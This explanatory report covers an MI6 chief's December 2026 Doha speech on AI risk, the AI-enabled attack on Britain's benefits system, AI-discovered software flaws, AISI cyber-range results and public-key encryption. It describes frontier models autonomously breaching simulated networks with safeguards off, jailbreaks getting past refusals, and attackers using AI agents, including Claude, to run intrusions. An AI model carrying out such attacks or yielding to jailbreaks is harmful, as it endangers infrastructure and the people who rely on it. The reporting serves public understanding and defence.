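# The MI6 chief's warning about AI at the Doha Forum, December 2026

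## What the MI6 chief said in Doha, and who she is

On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, warned about the dangers of artificial intelligence at the Doha Forum, an annual policy conference in Qatar. She said MI6 was tracking "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI, and she expected a period of widespread cyber disruption. She asked AI developers to let outsiders test their most advanced models before release, and said Britain and China could agree on hotlines for a crisis. Much of the speech dealt with the threat from AI, according to *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, though a good part also covered Russia and Iran.

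### MI6 and its chief

MI6 is officially the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), and its head is traditionally known by the letter C. As chief, Younger said in *MI6 'C' speech on fourth generation espionage* that staff call the service SIS and everyone else calls it MI6. It gathers secret intelligence abroad, mostly by recruiting agents, who are people with access to information who agree to pass it to Britain.

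MI6's sister agency MI5, the Security Service, protects Britain at home against terrorism, espionage and sabotage. GCHQ, the other sister agency, intercepts communications and works on codes and computer networks. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises the public and businesses on cyber defence. A separate government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Colleagues elsewhere in government therefore have more direct knowledge of software flaws and model testing than an MI6 chief does. MI6 can add knowledge of what foreign governments and armed groups intend to do with AI.

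MI6 chiefs seldom speak in public, because a harmless-looking detail can show a hostile government what MI6 knows, and from that, who told it. Until the 1990s, British governments did not acknowledge that the service existed. Recent chiefs have given occasional speeches. Metreweli's predecessor, Richard Moore, spoke about intelligence ties with France at the British Embassy in Paris on 29 November 2024 (SIS, 2024). In an earlier speech, which SIS also summarised, he argued that human sources matter even more in the age of AI. According to Reuters, the Doha speech was only the second time Metreweli had spoken publicly as chief.

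The first time was a year earlier, at MI6's London headquarters. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*, Metreweli (2025) said the service speaks publicly because it needs the trust and support of the British public and wants to attract recruits. She added that openness "does not mean revealing what must remain secret". Listeners can therefore expect such a speech to give conclusions but very little of the evidence behind them.

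Metreweli, the first woman to lead MI6, has spent nearly three decades in intelligence. According to Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, she studied anthropology at Pembroke College, Cambridge, joined MI6 in 1999, held operational posts in the Middle East and Europe, and also served at director level in MI5. She says she later studied psychology and AI, recruited and ran agents in hostile territory, and worked against terrorism and the spread of weapons. Her last job before becoming chief was Director General of Technology and Innovation. The holder of that post is known as "Q", like the gadget-maker in the James Bond films, and she described the work as turning new technologies "from threats to opportunities".

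News reports disagree about when she became chief because some confuse her appointment with her start in the job. The Independent's *MI6 chief says UK between peace and war* (2025) put her appointment in June 2025. She took over in the autumn, in October according to International Intrigue's *A spy chief's dark outlook*. A report by the French news agency AFP, published by Geo News as *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026), said she "became head of MI6 in June 2025", which is when she was appointed. An autumn start fits her reference in December 2025 to her "first few weeks".

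### The speech in order

Metreweli (2026) began *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026* with the forum's theme for the year, "redefining global trust", and told her hosts that Qatar had become indispensable to diplomacy by earning trust. She then named "conflict, tech and trust" as three forces that she sees acting on one another.

She counted more than 65 wars and armed disputes involving states in the previous year, and said that each is harder to settle because they overlap. North Korean troops, for instance, are in Russia. She said that rapid technological change holds great promise but also increases the pace and scale of every threat. Conflict and technology both weaken trust, her third force, because conflict creates suspicion and technology makes deception easy.

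From these she forecast that the world of 2027 would be one of "unpeace", a condition in which states harm one another without open war. She reasoned that war at least has rules. Everyone knows when they are at war, military doctrine governs what armies do, and negotiation can end it. Sabotage and hacking that fall short of war have no settled rules, so a targeted government struggles to know when and how to respond, which makes misjudgement more likely. In her view, a ceasefire that neither side believes in is not peace either.

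She did find reasons for optimism, which are relevant to what she later said about China. Over the year she had felt the value of "quiet channels" to Britain's adversaries, who are often as worried as Britain about how the world is changing. MI6 routinely keeps such channels open.

Turning to particular conflicts, Metreweli began with Ukraine. She put Russian casualties above 1.6 million, including more than 600,000 dead, and Russia's gains in 2026 at 0.3% of Ukrainian territory. She expected grinding attrition to remain the most likely course. Russia, she said, was frustrated at the front and was turning to sabotage, assassination attempts, espionage and cyberattacks across Europe. She also expected more "cognitive warfare", meaning a state's attempts to change what people in another country believe and how they make decisions, and described AI as a means of tailoring manipulation to each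 person on a large scale. Reuters noted that Russia has repeatedly denied waging such hybrid warfare. Metreweli also said that Britain did not want to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia and that a major conflict was avoidable.

She called for Iran to reach a diplomatic settlement with the United States. *MI6 chief warns Iran's actions could reignite war* (Mostafa, 2026) reported that she wanted it to bring "regional balance". She accused Tehran of holding the Strait of Hormuz hostage, rearming and harassing its neighbours, and said any of these could restart the war. She also quoted the Persian poet Rumi to the Iranians. Euronews' *UK spy chief describes a new era of "unpeace"* (2026) gave the line as "There is a field. I'll meet you there." This part of the speech drew the quickest rebuttal. *Tehran* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, reported that Iran's foreign ministry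 spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, said a country that had sided with the American and Israeli attackers "lacks the moral standing to lecture others". Iran's embassy in London also replied with a verse by Rumi.

AI and China came next.

### What she said about AI

Metreweli opened this passage by explaining why MI6 had a view on AI. She said the service had adopted AI early and was watching how others use and abuse it. It also takes part in safety debates and keeps in touch with the AI laboratories. She said all this gave MI6 "an unusual and privileged view of both the promise and the peril", as quoted in the Associated Press (AP) report *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026), carried by ABC News.

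Some terms need defining first. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to get in or do damage. A patch is an update that removes the flaw, and it protects only those who have installed it. Critical national infrastructure means the systems a country cannot do without, such as power, water, health care and payments. Cryptography is the mathematics of the codes that keep messages and bank transfers private. Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build more capable AI, which then helps to build the next. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public.

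The table sorts the statements in the passage by kind, because each kind needs different proof. It is based on agency reports and two articles with longer extracts, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) in Fortune and *MI6 chief wants crisis hotlines with China and AI testing before release* (Constantin, 2026) in The Next Web.

| Kind | What she said | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
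| Observation | People are using AI to accelerate conflict and drive mistrust | ABC News |
| Observation | In recent weeks defenders have raced to patch vulnerabilities that AI discovered | Geo News |
| Observation | AI capabilities have made "unprecedented leaps" | ABC News |
| Observation | Chinese laboratories are at the forefront of open-weight models | Lin |
| Observation | Nobody can recall a model after its release | Lin |
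| Risk that MI6 is tracking | AI might speed up access to chemical, biological or autonomous weapons | Constantin |
| Risk that MI6 is tracking | AI might help attacks on critical national infrastructure and on cryptography | Constantin |
| Forecast | A period of "broad, complex cyber disruption" lies ahead | Geo News |
| Forecast | Recursive self-improvement is "imminent" | ABC News |
| Request to developers | Let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release; put defenders first when a model has serious offensive abilities; keep a human at the point of decision | Lin |
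| Points for agreement with China | Crisis hotlines; incident reporting; testing and evaluation; a shared understanding that humans stay in control | Lin |
| Request to everyone | Follow national cyber security guidance | Geo News |

The observations are claims about the present that readers can check against the public record. She commits to much less when she describes the risks MI6 is tracking. Saying that MI6 is tracking something AI "might" do means that the service takes the possibility seriously, which would be true even if nobody had tried it yet. The forecasts sound firmer but have no dates. British intelligence assessments normally express probability using a fixed scale of terms, such as "likely" and "a realistic possibility", each of which stands for a range of percentages. "Imminent" is not on the scale. It could mean next month or the next few years, so it is hard to say what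 would prove her wrong.

She did not argue for that forecast either, but used it as a premise. She said that because self-improvement was imminent, governments and companies needed mechanisms to stop AI's abilities from outrunning human oversight. People who reject the forecast may still want such mechanisms.

In these requests, pre-release testing means that people outside the developer examine a model before the public can use it. Incident reporting is an agreed duty or practice of telling others when an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so. Metreweli complained that AISI, which does pre-release testing for Britain, is tiny compared with the industry. It receives 0.004% of what the world spends on AI, according to Constantin's report of the speech. The comparison is loose, since most of the world's AI spending goes on chips and data centres, and testing needs far fewer of either.

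### Her wording and the headlines

Several reports made the speech sharper or narrower than it was, most clearly on who might misuse AI. AP wrote that "rogue actors" may use it to develop weapons, but put those two words outside its quotation marks. Metreweli named no actor in the sentence as Reuters quoted it. Corbett (2026), in *MI6 tracking 'potentially catastrophic risks' linked to AI*, for the Press Association, also summed up the risks without naming one. The difference matters for policy because "rogue actors" suggests terrorists and criminals, against whom a developer's safeguards and customer checks might help. Her sentence also covers governments with weapons programmes, which can train their own models. AP did report her as saying, elsewhere in the speech, that MI6 watches the use of AI by states as well.

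The agencies also quoted the same sentence slightly differently. In Reuters's version, AI speeds up "access to the development of" such weapons, while AFP's has "access to or the development of" them. AFP's version makes better sense, and it covers both obtaining an existing weapon and making a new one. Reuters also quoted her as saying that cryptography underpins "our society", which AP paraphrased as the global economy. Her phrase is broader, since governments also depend on codes to protect secrets unrelated to commerce.

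Fortune's headline used the phrase "unprecedented danger". *UK MI6 Spy Chief Warns of AI Peril* (2026), Asharq Al-Awsat's version of the Reuters story, presented this as something AI might bring about amid global tension. In the official transcript, the phrase comes near the start, at the end of the MI6 chief's argument about unpeace and well before the section on AI. She presented AI as only part of the danger, which begins with hostile acts that no rules govern and the misjudgements they invite, and which increasingly accessible autonomous tools then make worse. She said only that "we may face" it.

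AP changed its headline during the day. In the first version, she warned of "AI peril". A later one, Newsday's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026), put "catastrophic risks" in quotation marks but dropped the "potentially" in front of it, though the article itself included the word. AP also shortened her main request to developers, reporting that they should open their laboratories and technologies to testing. Constantin and Lin both report that she asked for tests before release. That timing is central to her request, because she called release "a one-way door".

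Lastly, the reports go further than she did on China. Asharq Al-Awsat wrote of cooperation between "the West" and China, but the sentences Lin quotes are about Britain and China. Lin's and Constantin's headlines describe her as seeking or wanting hotlines. She said the two countries "can agree on" them, describing a possible deal without announcing any talks.

### What had changed since December 2025

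In her first speech, a year earlier, Metreweli had discussed AI mainly as something MI6 would use in its own work. She said the service would use it "to augment, not replace, our human skills", and that officers should become as comfortable with code as with human sources. Harding (2025), in *Britain's new spy chief Blaise Metreweli*, led with her message that MI6 officers must "master technology". She also warned that robots and drones running on AI were devastating on the battlefield, that discoveries that cure disease could also yield weapons, and that some algorithms were becoming "as powerful as states". But she asked nothing of the companies that build AI, and she did not raise the testing of models or AI that improves itself.

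The Cipher Brief's *Human agency in a technology mediated world*, a commentary on that first speech, praised her view that technology's effects depend on how people govern it. She presented this as a general principle in 2025, and in Doha she added demands addressed to developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai".

The change on China is larger. In her 2025 speech, she spent only one sentence on the country, calling it central to the century's transformation and saying that MI6 must keep informing the government about its rise. She was deliberately brief, having announced that she would skip the usual tour of threats and concentrate on Russia. In Doha she still acknowledged China's challenge to British security, but also said that its government has "a valuable voice" in how the world manages AI. She had already promised in 2025 to keep engaging, "with respect", with states that work against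 Britain, and in Doha she added AI as a subject for that engagement.

Constantin notes that MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, had already opened an AI threat centre in October 2026. On the Monday before the Doha speech, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI tools had enabled an attack on Britain's benefits system. The new centre shows that MI5 is assigning staff to AI threats, but it is weaker evidence of how large the threat is, since a careful agency would also set one up for a danger it did not yet understand.

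### How much weight her word carries

Metreweli published no evidence for what she said about AI. She described no case of someone using a model to pursue a weapon, and she did not say how likely any of the risks were. She relied on her position, which gives her access to secret reporting and to the laboratories. That access gives her warning some weight, because MI6 may well know of unreported attempts that it could not describe without exposing a source. But the same secrecy keeps outsiders from finding mistakes, and British intelligence has made serious ones. In September 2002 the government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that drew on MI6 reporting, and after the invasion inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

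She also spoke as an official of a government whose leader, Burnham, wants an international agreement on AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of leading industrial and developing economies, in 2027, and Metreweli told the forum that it would use the presidency to seek that agreement. An alarming account of the risks helps the case for an agreement, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere but not to think the account false. Centrum Balticum cautions that every generation since 1945 has believed its world was more dangerous and uncertain than the one before, as the language of old defence reviews shows. Metreweli's two speeches fit this pattern. She said in 2025 that the world was more dangerous than it had been for decades, and in 2026 that the threats had "sharpened".

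Her authority matters most for her claims about the intentions of foreign states and armed groups, because MI6 has sources on them that nobody else has, but she gave the least detail there. Developers and independent researchers openly discuss self-improving AI and open-weight models, so outsiders don't need to rely on her for those claims. They don't need to rely on her about the race to patch software either, because companies publish many of the flaws and the dates of their fixes.

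## Software flaws found by AI and the attack on Britain's benefits system

Metreweli based her forecast of "broad, complex cyber disruption" on the race to patch flaws found by AI before attackers can use them, according to AFP's report in Al-Monitor. Published evidence from 2026 supports her description of the race, with models finding large numbers of flaws and software makers issuing fixes in bulk. The evidence linking this race to disruption is weaker. British officials describe a sharp rise in attacks that use AI, but they say the attackers have been getting in through old, familiar weaknesses.

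### From a flaw to an installed patch

Fixing a software flaw takes four steps. Someone finds the flaw, then reports it to the company or volunteers who maintain the software. The maintainers write and publish a patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. Until they do, an attacker who learns of the flaw can exploit it. Publishing the patch raises the danger for a time, because it shows attackers what was wrong and some people are slow to install it.

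AI speeds up finding flaws and can help with patches, but it does much less to speed up installing them, which is slow for practical reasons. A hospital cannot restart a scanner with a patient inside, and a bank tests each update first because a bad one could halt payments. This caution is reasonable, since a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

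An example with invented numbers shows what happens when flaws are found faster but patches are not installed faster. An organisation's staff install patches in the order they arrive and can install 100 a month. Its suppliers publish 100 a month, so no backlog builds up. AI then doubles the rate at which flaws are found, and the suppliers publish 200 patches a month for six months before returning to 100.

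| Month | Published | Installed | Waiting at month's end | Wait for the newest patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 100 | 100 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 1 month |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 3 months |
| 6 | 200 | 100 | 600 | 6 months |
| 12 | 100 | 100 | 600 | 6 months |

The queue grows by 100 a month during the surge and then stays at 600, because the staff can only keep pace with new arrivals. To clear it in a year, they would have to install 150 a month. Until then, each new patch waits about six months, but City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* put the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack at days, and said AI could cut it to hours.

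Sensible staff would install the most urgent patches first. If only 20 of the 200 monthly patches fix flaws that an outsider could reach and seriously abuse, staff can install those at once and let the rest wait. The harm from a surge depends on how well an organisation can identify the urgent patches and how many of its systems are exposed to the internet. Big banks employ people to sort patches and limit exposure, but a small firm or a clinic may have nobody to do either.

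The NCSC expected this split, writing in a forecast for the period to 2027 that there would "almost certainly" be a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. It also saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or did not change. On the official scale, that phrase means a chance of roughly 40 to 50%, which is more precise than Metreweli's forecast.

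### What the models have found

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model from spring 2026, has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. Anthropic says the model can also turn a zero-day, a flaw still unknown to the software's maker, into a working attack.

Richard Horne, the chief executive of Britain's NCSC, said when he launched the agency's annual review on 3 November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month, he said. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix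 flaws faster than ever.

These counts are good evidence that the discovery of flaws has sped up, but weaker evidence of danger, because many fixes close flaws that no attacker could have used. Martin also noted that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Defenders may have been patching flaws before attackers could use them, or attackers may not yet have caught up with the number of new flaws. Knowing how many patches had still to be installed would help show which explanation is right, but that information is spread across many thousands of organisations.

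### How well the models attack

AISI tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks by having them try to break into simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. The models' results improved quickly over 2026.

According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report on a later round of tests, gives the success rates for the earlier ranges. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives those for the hardest range, Zero Energy.

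| Range | What it simulates | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Company network, attack of 32 steps | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, newer version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Newer Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Better defended company network | GPT-5.6 Sol none; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12 |

AISI planted no way into Zero Energy, whereas it had left a weak path for models to find in its earlier company range, The Last Ones. That difference matters more than Zero Energy's size. AISI built the new range with the security firm SpecterOps to follow many of the practices that experts recommend. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes the imaginary victim as a company producing sensitive commercial research. OpenAI's two newest models found routes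 anyway. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said his staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

The five hours and $50 reported in headlines were for the fastest run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. That is a reduction of nearly two-thirds in time and about 60% in cost. An attacker could afford to try hundreds of targets at either price.

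AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what the public can get from them. OpenAI tested the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, and an attacker can ask again. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts it considers high-risk and has the model refuse more of their requests. Such safeguards do not constrain a government that trains its own model, or people using open-weight models once those models reach the same level.

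A second set of tests used real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. From the first to the second, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on challenges labelled Easy, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard. Neither model solved any labelled Elite, which suggests that GPT-6 Astra still could not compromise the best-protected real systems. The labels are a rough guide to difficulty at best, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones.

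OpenAI calls its own threshold for alarm Critical. A model qualifies if it can create working zero-day attacks of every severity against many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at its launch in November, and AISI said its results supported the rating for both Astra models.

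### Attacks that already use AI

In an AI-enabled attack, AI tools do some of the work, from writing a convincing email to carrying out nearly all of the break-in. The NCSC reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers had harmed many organisations using programs that let an AI model plan and run an attack largely by itself. Security testers had developed these programs to probe systems with the owners' permission. One of them was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

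According to the NCSC, the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and the programs gave a typical attacker no new abilities, but they made attacks faster, more thorough, more persistent and cheaper. The programs could find in minutes a forgotten password key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. They also create a lot of conspicuous activity on a network, so defenders who are watching can spot them, though the NCSC warned that later versions might be harder to detect.

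This seems to conflict with the Zero Energy result a week later, in which models broke into a well-defended network on their own. The likely explanation is that the NCSC was describing the tools attackers had, mainly cheap open-weight models and illegally resold access to commercial ones, while AISI was testing the best model available with its safeguards off. If so, defenders have roughly as long to prepare as it takes attackers to get models as good as the ones AISI tested.

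AI is uncovering new software flaws, which makers are hurrying to fix. Separately, attackers are using AI to exploit old mistakes. Metreweli spoke about the new flaws, while the attacks that the NCSC describes come from the old mistakes. A new patch does not protect a system if someone has left its password key exposed.

Few victims can tell how much of an attack AI carried out, because they usually have only the traces left on their own machines. In the best-documented case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude for 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic could estimate the share because the hackers had used its own service, where it could see their requests.

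Other agency heads had given warnings before Metreweli, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, in May 2026. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, wrote of the coming change in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Horne spoke in November of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) also forecast AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blamed years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

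These warnings carry less weight together than their number suggests, because the agencies share intelligence and the NCSC is part of GCHQ. Horne's warning is the most useful for testing Metreweli's forecast, since the NCSC counts incidents and can publish the total. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that officials say Britain already faces nationally significant attacks several times a week, most of them driven by hostile states. A high total in 2027 would therefore not by itself prove that AI was responsible.

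### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Britain's benefits system suffered a large disruption nine days before the speech. On Thursday 26 November, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began taking online services down after noticing suspicious activity. The DWP spends more than any other government department and pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. Reports differ on when staff first noticed the activity. Faisal (2026), in *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge*, puts it on Wednesday evening, while Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026) says Thursday night.

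In a notice on the Friday morning, the department said it had acted "as a precaution" and described the event only as a "cyber incident" (DWP, 2026). ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026) reported that by Saturday the department had confirmed a deliberate attack. The attackers had tried to gain unauthorised access, according to Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026), which relays reporting by The Guardian. The government has not said how far they got.

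The shutdown closed the online portals for the state pension, Universal Credit (the main benefit for people on low incomes or out of work) and Personal Independence Payment (which helps with the extra costs of disability). All 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants lost access to their online journals, the accounts they use to manage their claims. People could not make new claims online or report changes to existing ones. The shutdown also disrupted Tell Us Once, which lets a bereaved family report a death to several public bodies at once.

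Regular payments continued at about 2.5 million a day. But some claimants reported missed or late payments, and the department moved 600 civil servants to its phone lines, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026). The charity Citizens Advice published guidance, *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack*, on problems it expected people to face, including missing payments, claims that needed backdating because people could not make them in time, penalties, and fraudsters taking advantage of the confusion.

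Universal Credit came back online on 2 December, six days after the shutdown, while the pension and disability services stayed down, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*. Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* that the department had warned access might come and go at first. Some services were still offline on the day Metreweli spoke, according to Newsday.

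The department switched the services off itself. That was probably wise, since some of the affected systems held personal data, though the department said it had found no evidence that any had been lost. But because the shutdown was the department's decision, the length of the outage is weak evidence of how skilled the attackers were or how much AI helped them. A clumsy attack that staff could not quickly understand might also have closed the portals for a week.

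### What "AI-enabled" meant

On Monday 30 November Burnham answered questions from the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who examine the prime minister's work. He said that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated an attack that used AI tools, and later in the same answer he said, "we are confirming that it was an ..." Others in government were more cautious that day. Downing Street said the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI tools, and the Work and Pensions Secretary, Pat McFadden, told MPs that his department "believed" AI had enabled it. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports these statements together.

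Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because the ordinary automated programs that attackers have used for decades also work faster than any person. The attack's "nature" could be stronger evidence. An AI agent changes its approach after each failure, while an ordinary program repeats a fixed list. The NCSC had described this kind of adaptation only days earlier, and investigators may well have recognised it. But Burnham was talking about what staff saw "when the attack became apparent", which doesn't explain how the attackers first got in.

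The government has not named a suspect, and McFadden said identifying the attacker would take time. It also has not said which agency concluded that AI was involved, or whether AI helped human hackers or ran the attack by itself. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that Canada made a similar claim on the same day about a break-in to its export-permit system.

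Burnham also told the committee that the NCSC had logged more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (Constantin, 2026, *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*). November's count was therefore more than six times the monthly average for that period, a steep rise even if some of it comes from investigators having learned what to look for. Without the underlying numbers, though, outsiders can't tell whether the monthly count rose from 5 to 35 or from 500 to 3,500.

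The attack is good evidence for Metreweli's forecast in one respect, since it shows that a single incident can disrupt services for millions of people. It is not yet evidence of the patch race, because the government has not said whether the attackers used a newly found flaw, an old unpatched one or a stolen password. The investigation that Burnham ordered may establish which. He also commissioned a quick review of cyber defences in every department. In January 2026 the government had admitted that its approach to its own cyber security had failed. It had also dropped its target of protecting all its organisations from known vulnerabilities by 2030, which it considered impossible.

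### What the NCSC advises

Owners can already act on known vulnerabilities, and the NCSC has told organisations since May to expect a flood of fixes for them. In *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'*, the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, described the cause as "technical debt", the unsolved problems that build up when organisations choose short-term gains over sturdy products. Skilled people using AI can now exploit these problems at scale. The agency warned that delays in installing fixes would raise the risk, and that owners might have to stop using old technology that they could not secure.

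After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC sharpened its advice, telling organisations on 1 December to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Reducing exposure is the more practical measure, because an organisation that takes a forgotten server off the internet no longer has to rush to patch it against outside attackers. Patching within hours leaves little time to test an update, so it makes most sense for systems that outsiders can reach and least for systems such as the machines that control a water plant.

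The agency said in November that good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Metreweli also meant good practice when she asked everyone to follow national guidance, which was her least dramatic request and probably her most useful.

### Whether defenders gain in the end

Some security experts expect AI to favour defenders eventually, and their reasoning is sound, if incomplete. A software maker has the full source code and can use a model to search it for flaws before selling the product. If a flaw is fixed then, nobody has to report it later or issue and install a patch. Old programs also contain a limited number of flaws, so the flood of patches in 2026 may be a one-off effect of clearing them out. AISI and the NCSC have set out how defenders could use AI to harden systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response, which AISI describes as a way to "retain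 a defender advantage". Even in their June warning, the Five Eyes agencies said AI would improve defence over time.

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on AI systems to defend a network by themselves. An attacker's agent can fail a hundred times and lose a few dollars, but a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a payment system even once causes the disruption an attacker would want. The week of closed portals at the DWP gives an idea of how disruptive a shutdown can be, even when people make the decision.

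Chismon could be right about the next few years and the optimists about the ten after that. The long-run gain depends on makers checking new code before they sell it, on AI-written code not adding flaws faster than AI removes them, and on owners replacing equipment that nobody can patch. Better models don't guarantee any of this, and organisations have so far preferred not to spend the money to replace that equipment.

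### Giving defenders the model first

Metreweli asked developers to put defenders first when a model has serious offensive abilities, in an attempt to give defence the advantage during this period. A developer delays a new model's public release and gives chosen software makers early access, so they can search their own products and publish fixes before attackers can use a model of the same strength. Anthropic has done this with Mythos Preview under the name Project Glasswing, whose first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI has also restricted some of its bug-finding abilities while vendors used them to repair their products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"*.

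The head start allows time to find, report and patch flaws, but not to install the patches, and in the example above a patch could wait six months in the queue. If an AI developer gave software makers three months, customers who install patches quickly would be protected, but the others would still have flaws that had been made public. A longer delay would help these slower customers, but the developer would lose sales, and a rival might release an equally capable model in the meantime.

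Metreweli did not say who should decide when an ability is serious enough, or how long a developer should wait. OpenAI's Critical rating could serve as a trigger, but the company released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public the same month it rated the model Critical, relying on safeguards to stop misuse. Early access also lets private companies choose whom to protect first. They have good reason to start with makers of widely used products, since one fix to Windows or Linux protects many machines.

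That choice leaves out organisations that run software but do not make it, as well as small suppliers and volunteers outside the programmes. Governments in other countries depend on the judgement of a few American firms. Departments such as the DWP also tend to have old, custom-built systems, which no outside vendor will check as part of its own product. These departments would need their own access to the models, staff who know how to use them, and time to install fixes for the flaws they find.

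## AI and the encryption that protects banking and government

Metreweli counted attacks on cryptography among the "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI that MI6 was tracking. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption in use today. The AP report in Newsday linked her remark to that announcement. British and American officials say the discovery poses no immediate threat to the public. They won't say which encryption it affects, so outsiders have had to judge its seriousness from the advice that came with it.

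A mathematical weakness in an encryption method is harder to deal with than the software flaws that makers are racing to patch. A software flaw is a mistake in one product, but a mathematical weakness affects every product that uses the method, however carefully its maker wrote it. The remedy is to switch to a different method or a longer key. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, lists bank passwords, phone calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and city power grids among the things that cryptography protects.

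### How public-key encryption works

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. A customer opening a bank's website for the first time shares no secret key with the bank. Public-key encryption solves this with a pair of keys. The bank publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the other private to decrypt it.

The oldest practical system of this kind is RSA, which its three inventors published in 1978. It works as follows, with numbers far too small for real use:

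1. The bank picks two secret prime numbers, 5 and 11. It publishes their product, 55, together with the number 3.
2. A customer wants to send the number 7. She raises it to the power 3, which gives 343, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 13.
3. The bank raises 13 to the power of its private key, 27, and divides by 55. The remainder is 7, the original message.

The bank worked out its private key from the two primes. It subtracted 1 from each and multiplied the results, 4 and 10, to get 40. It then looked for a number that, multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40. It found 27, because 3 × 27 is 81. An eavesdropper who sees 55, 3 and 13 can do the same calculation only after factoring 55 into 5 and 11. That is easy for 55, but a typical real key uses a product of more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a way to factor a well-made one quickly enough to be useful.

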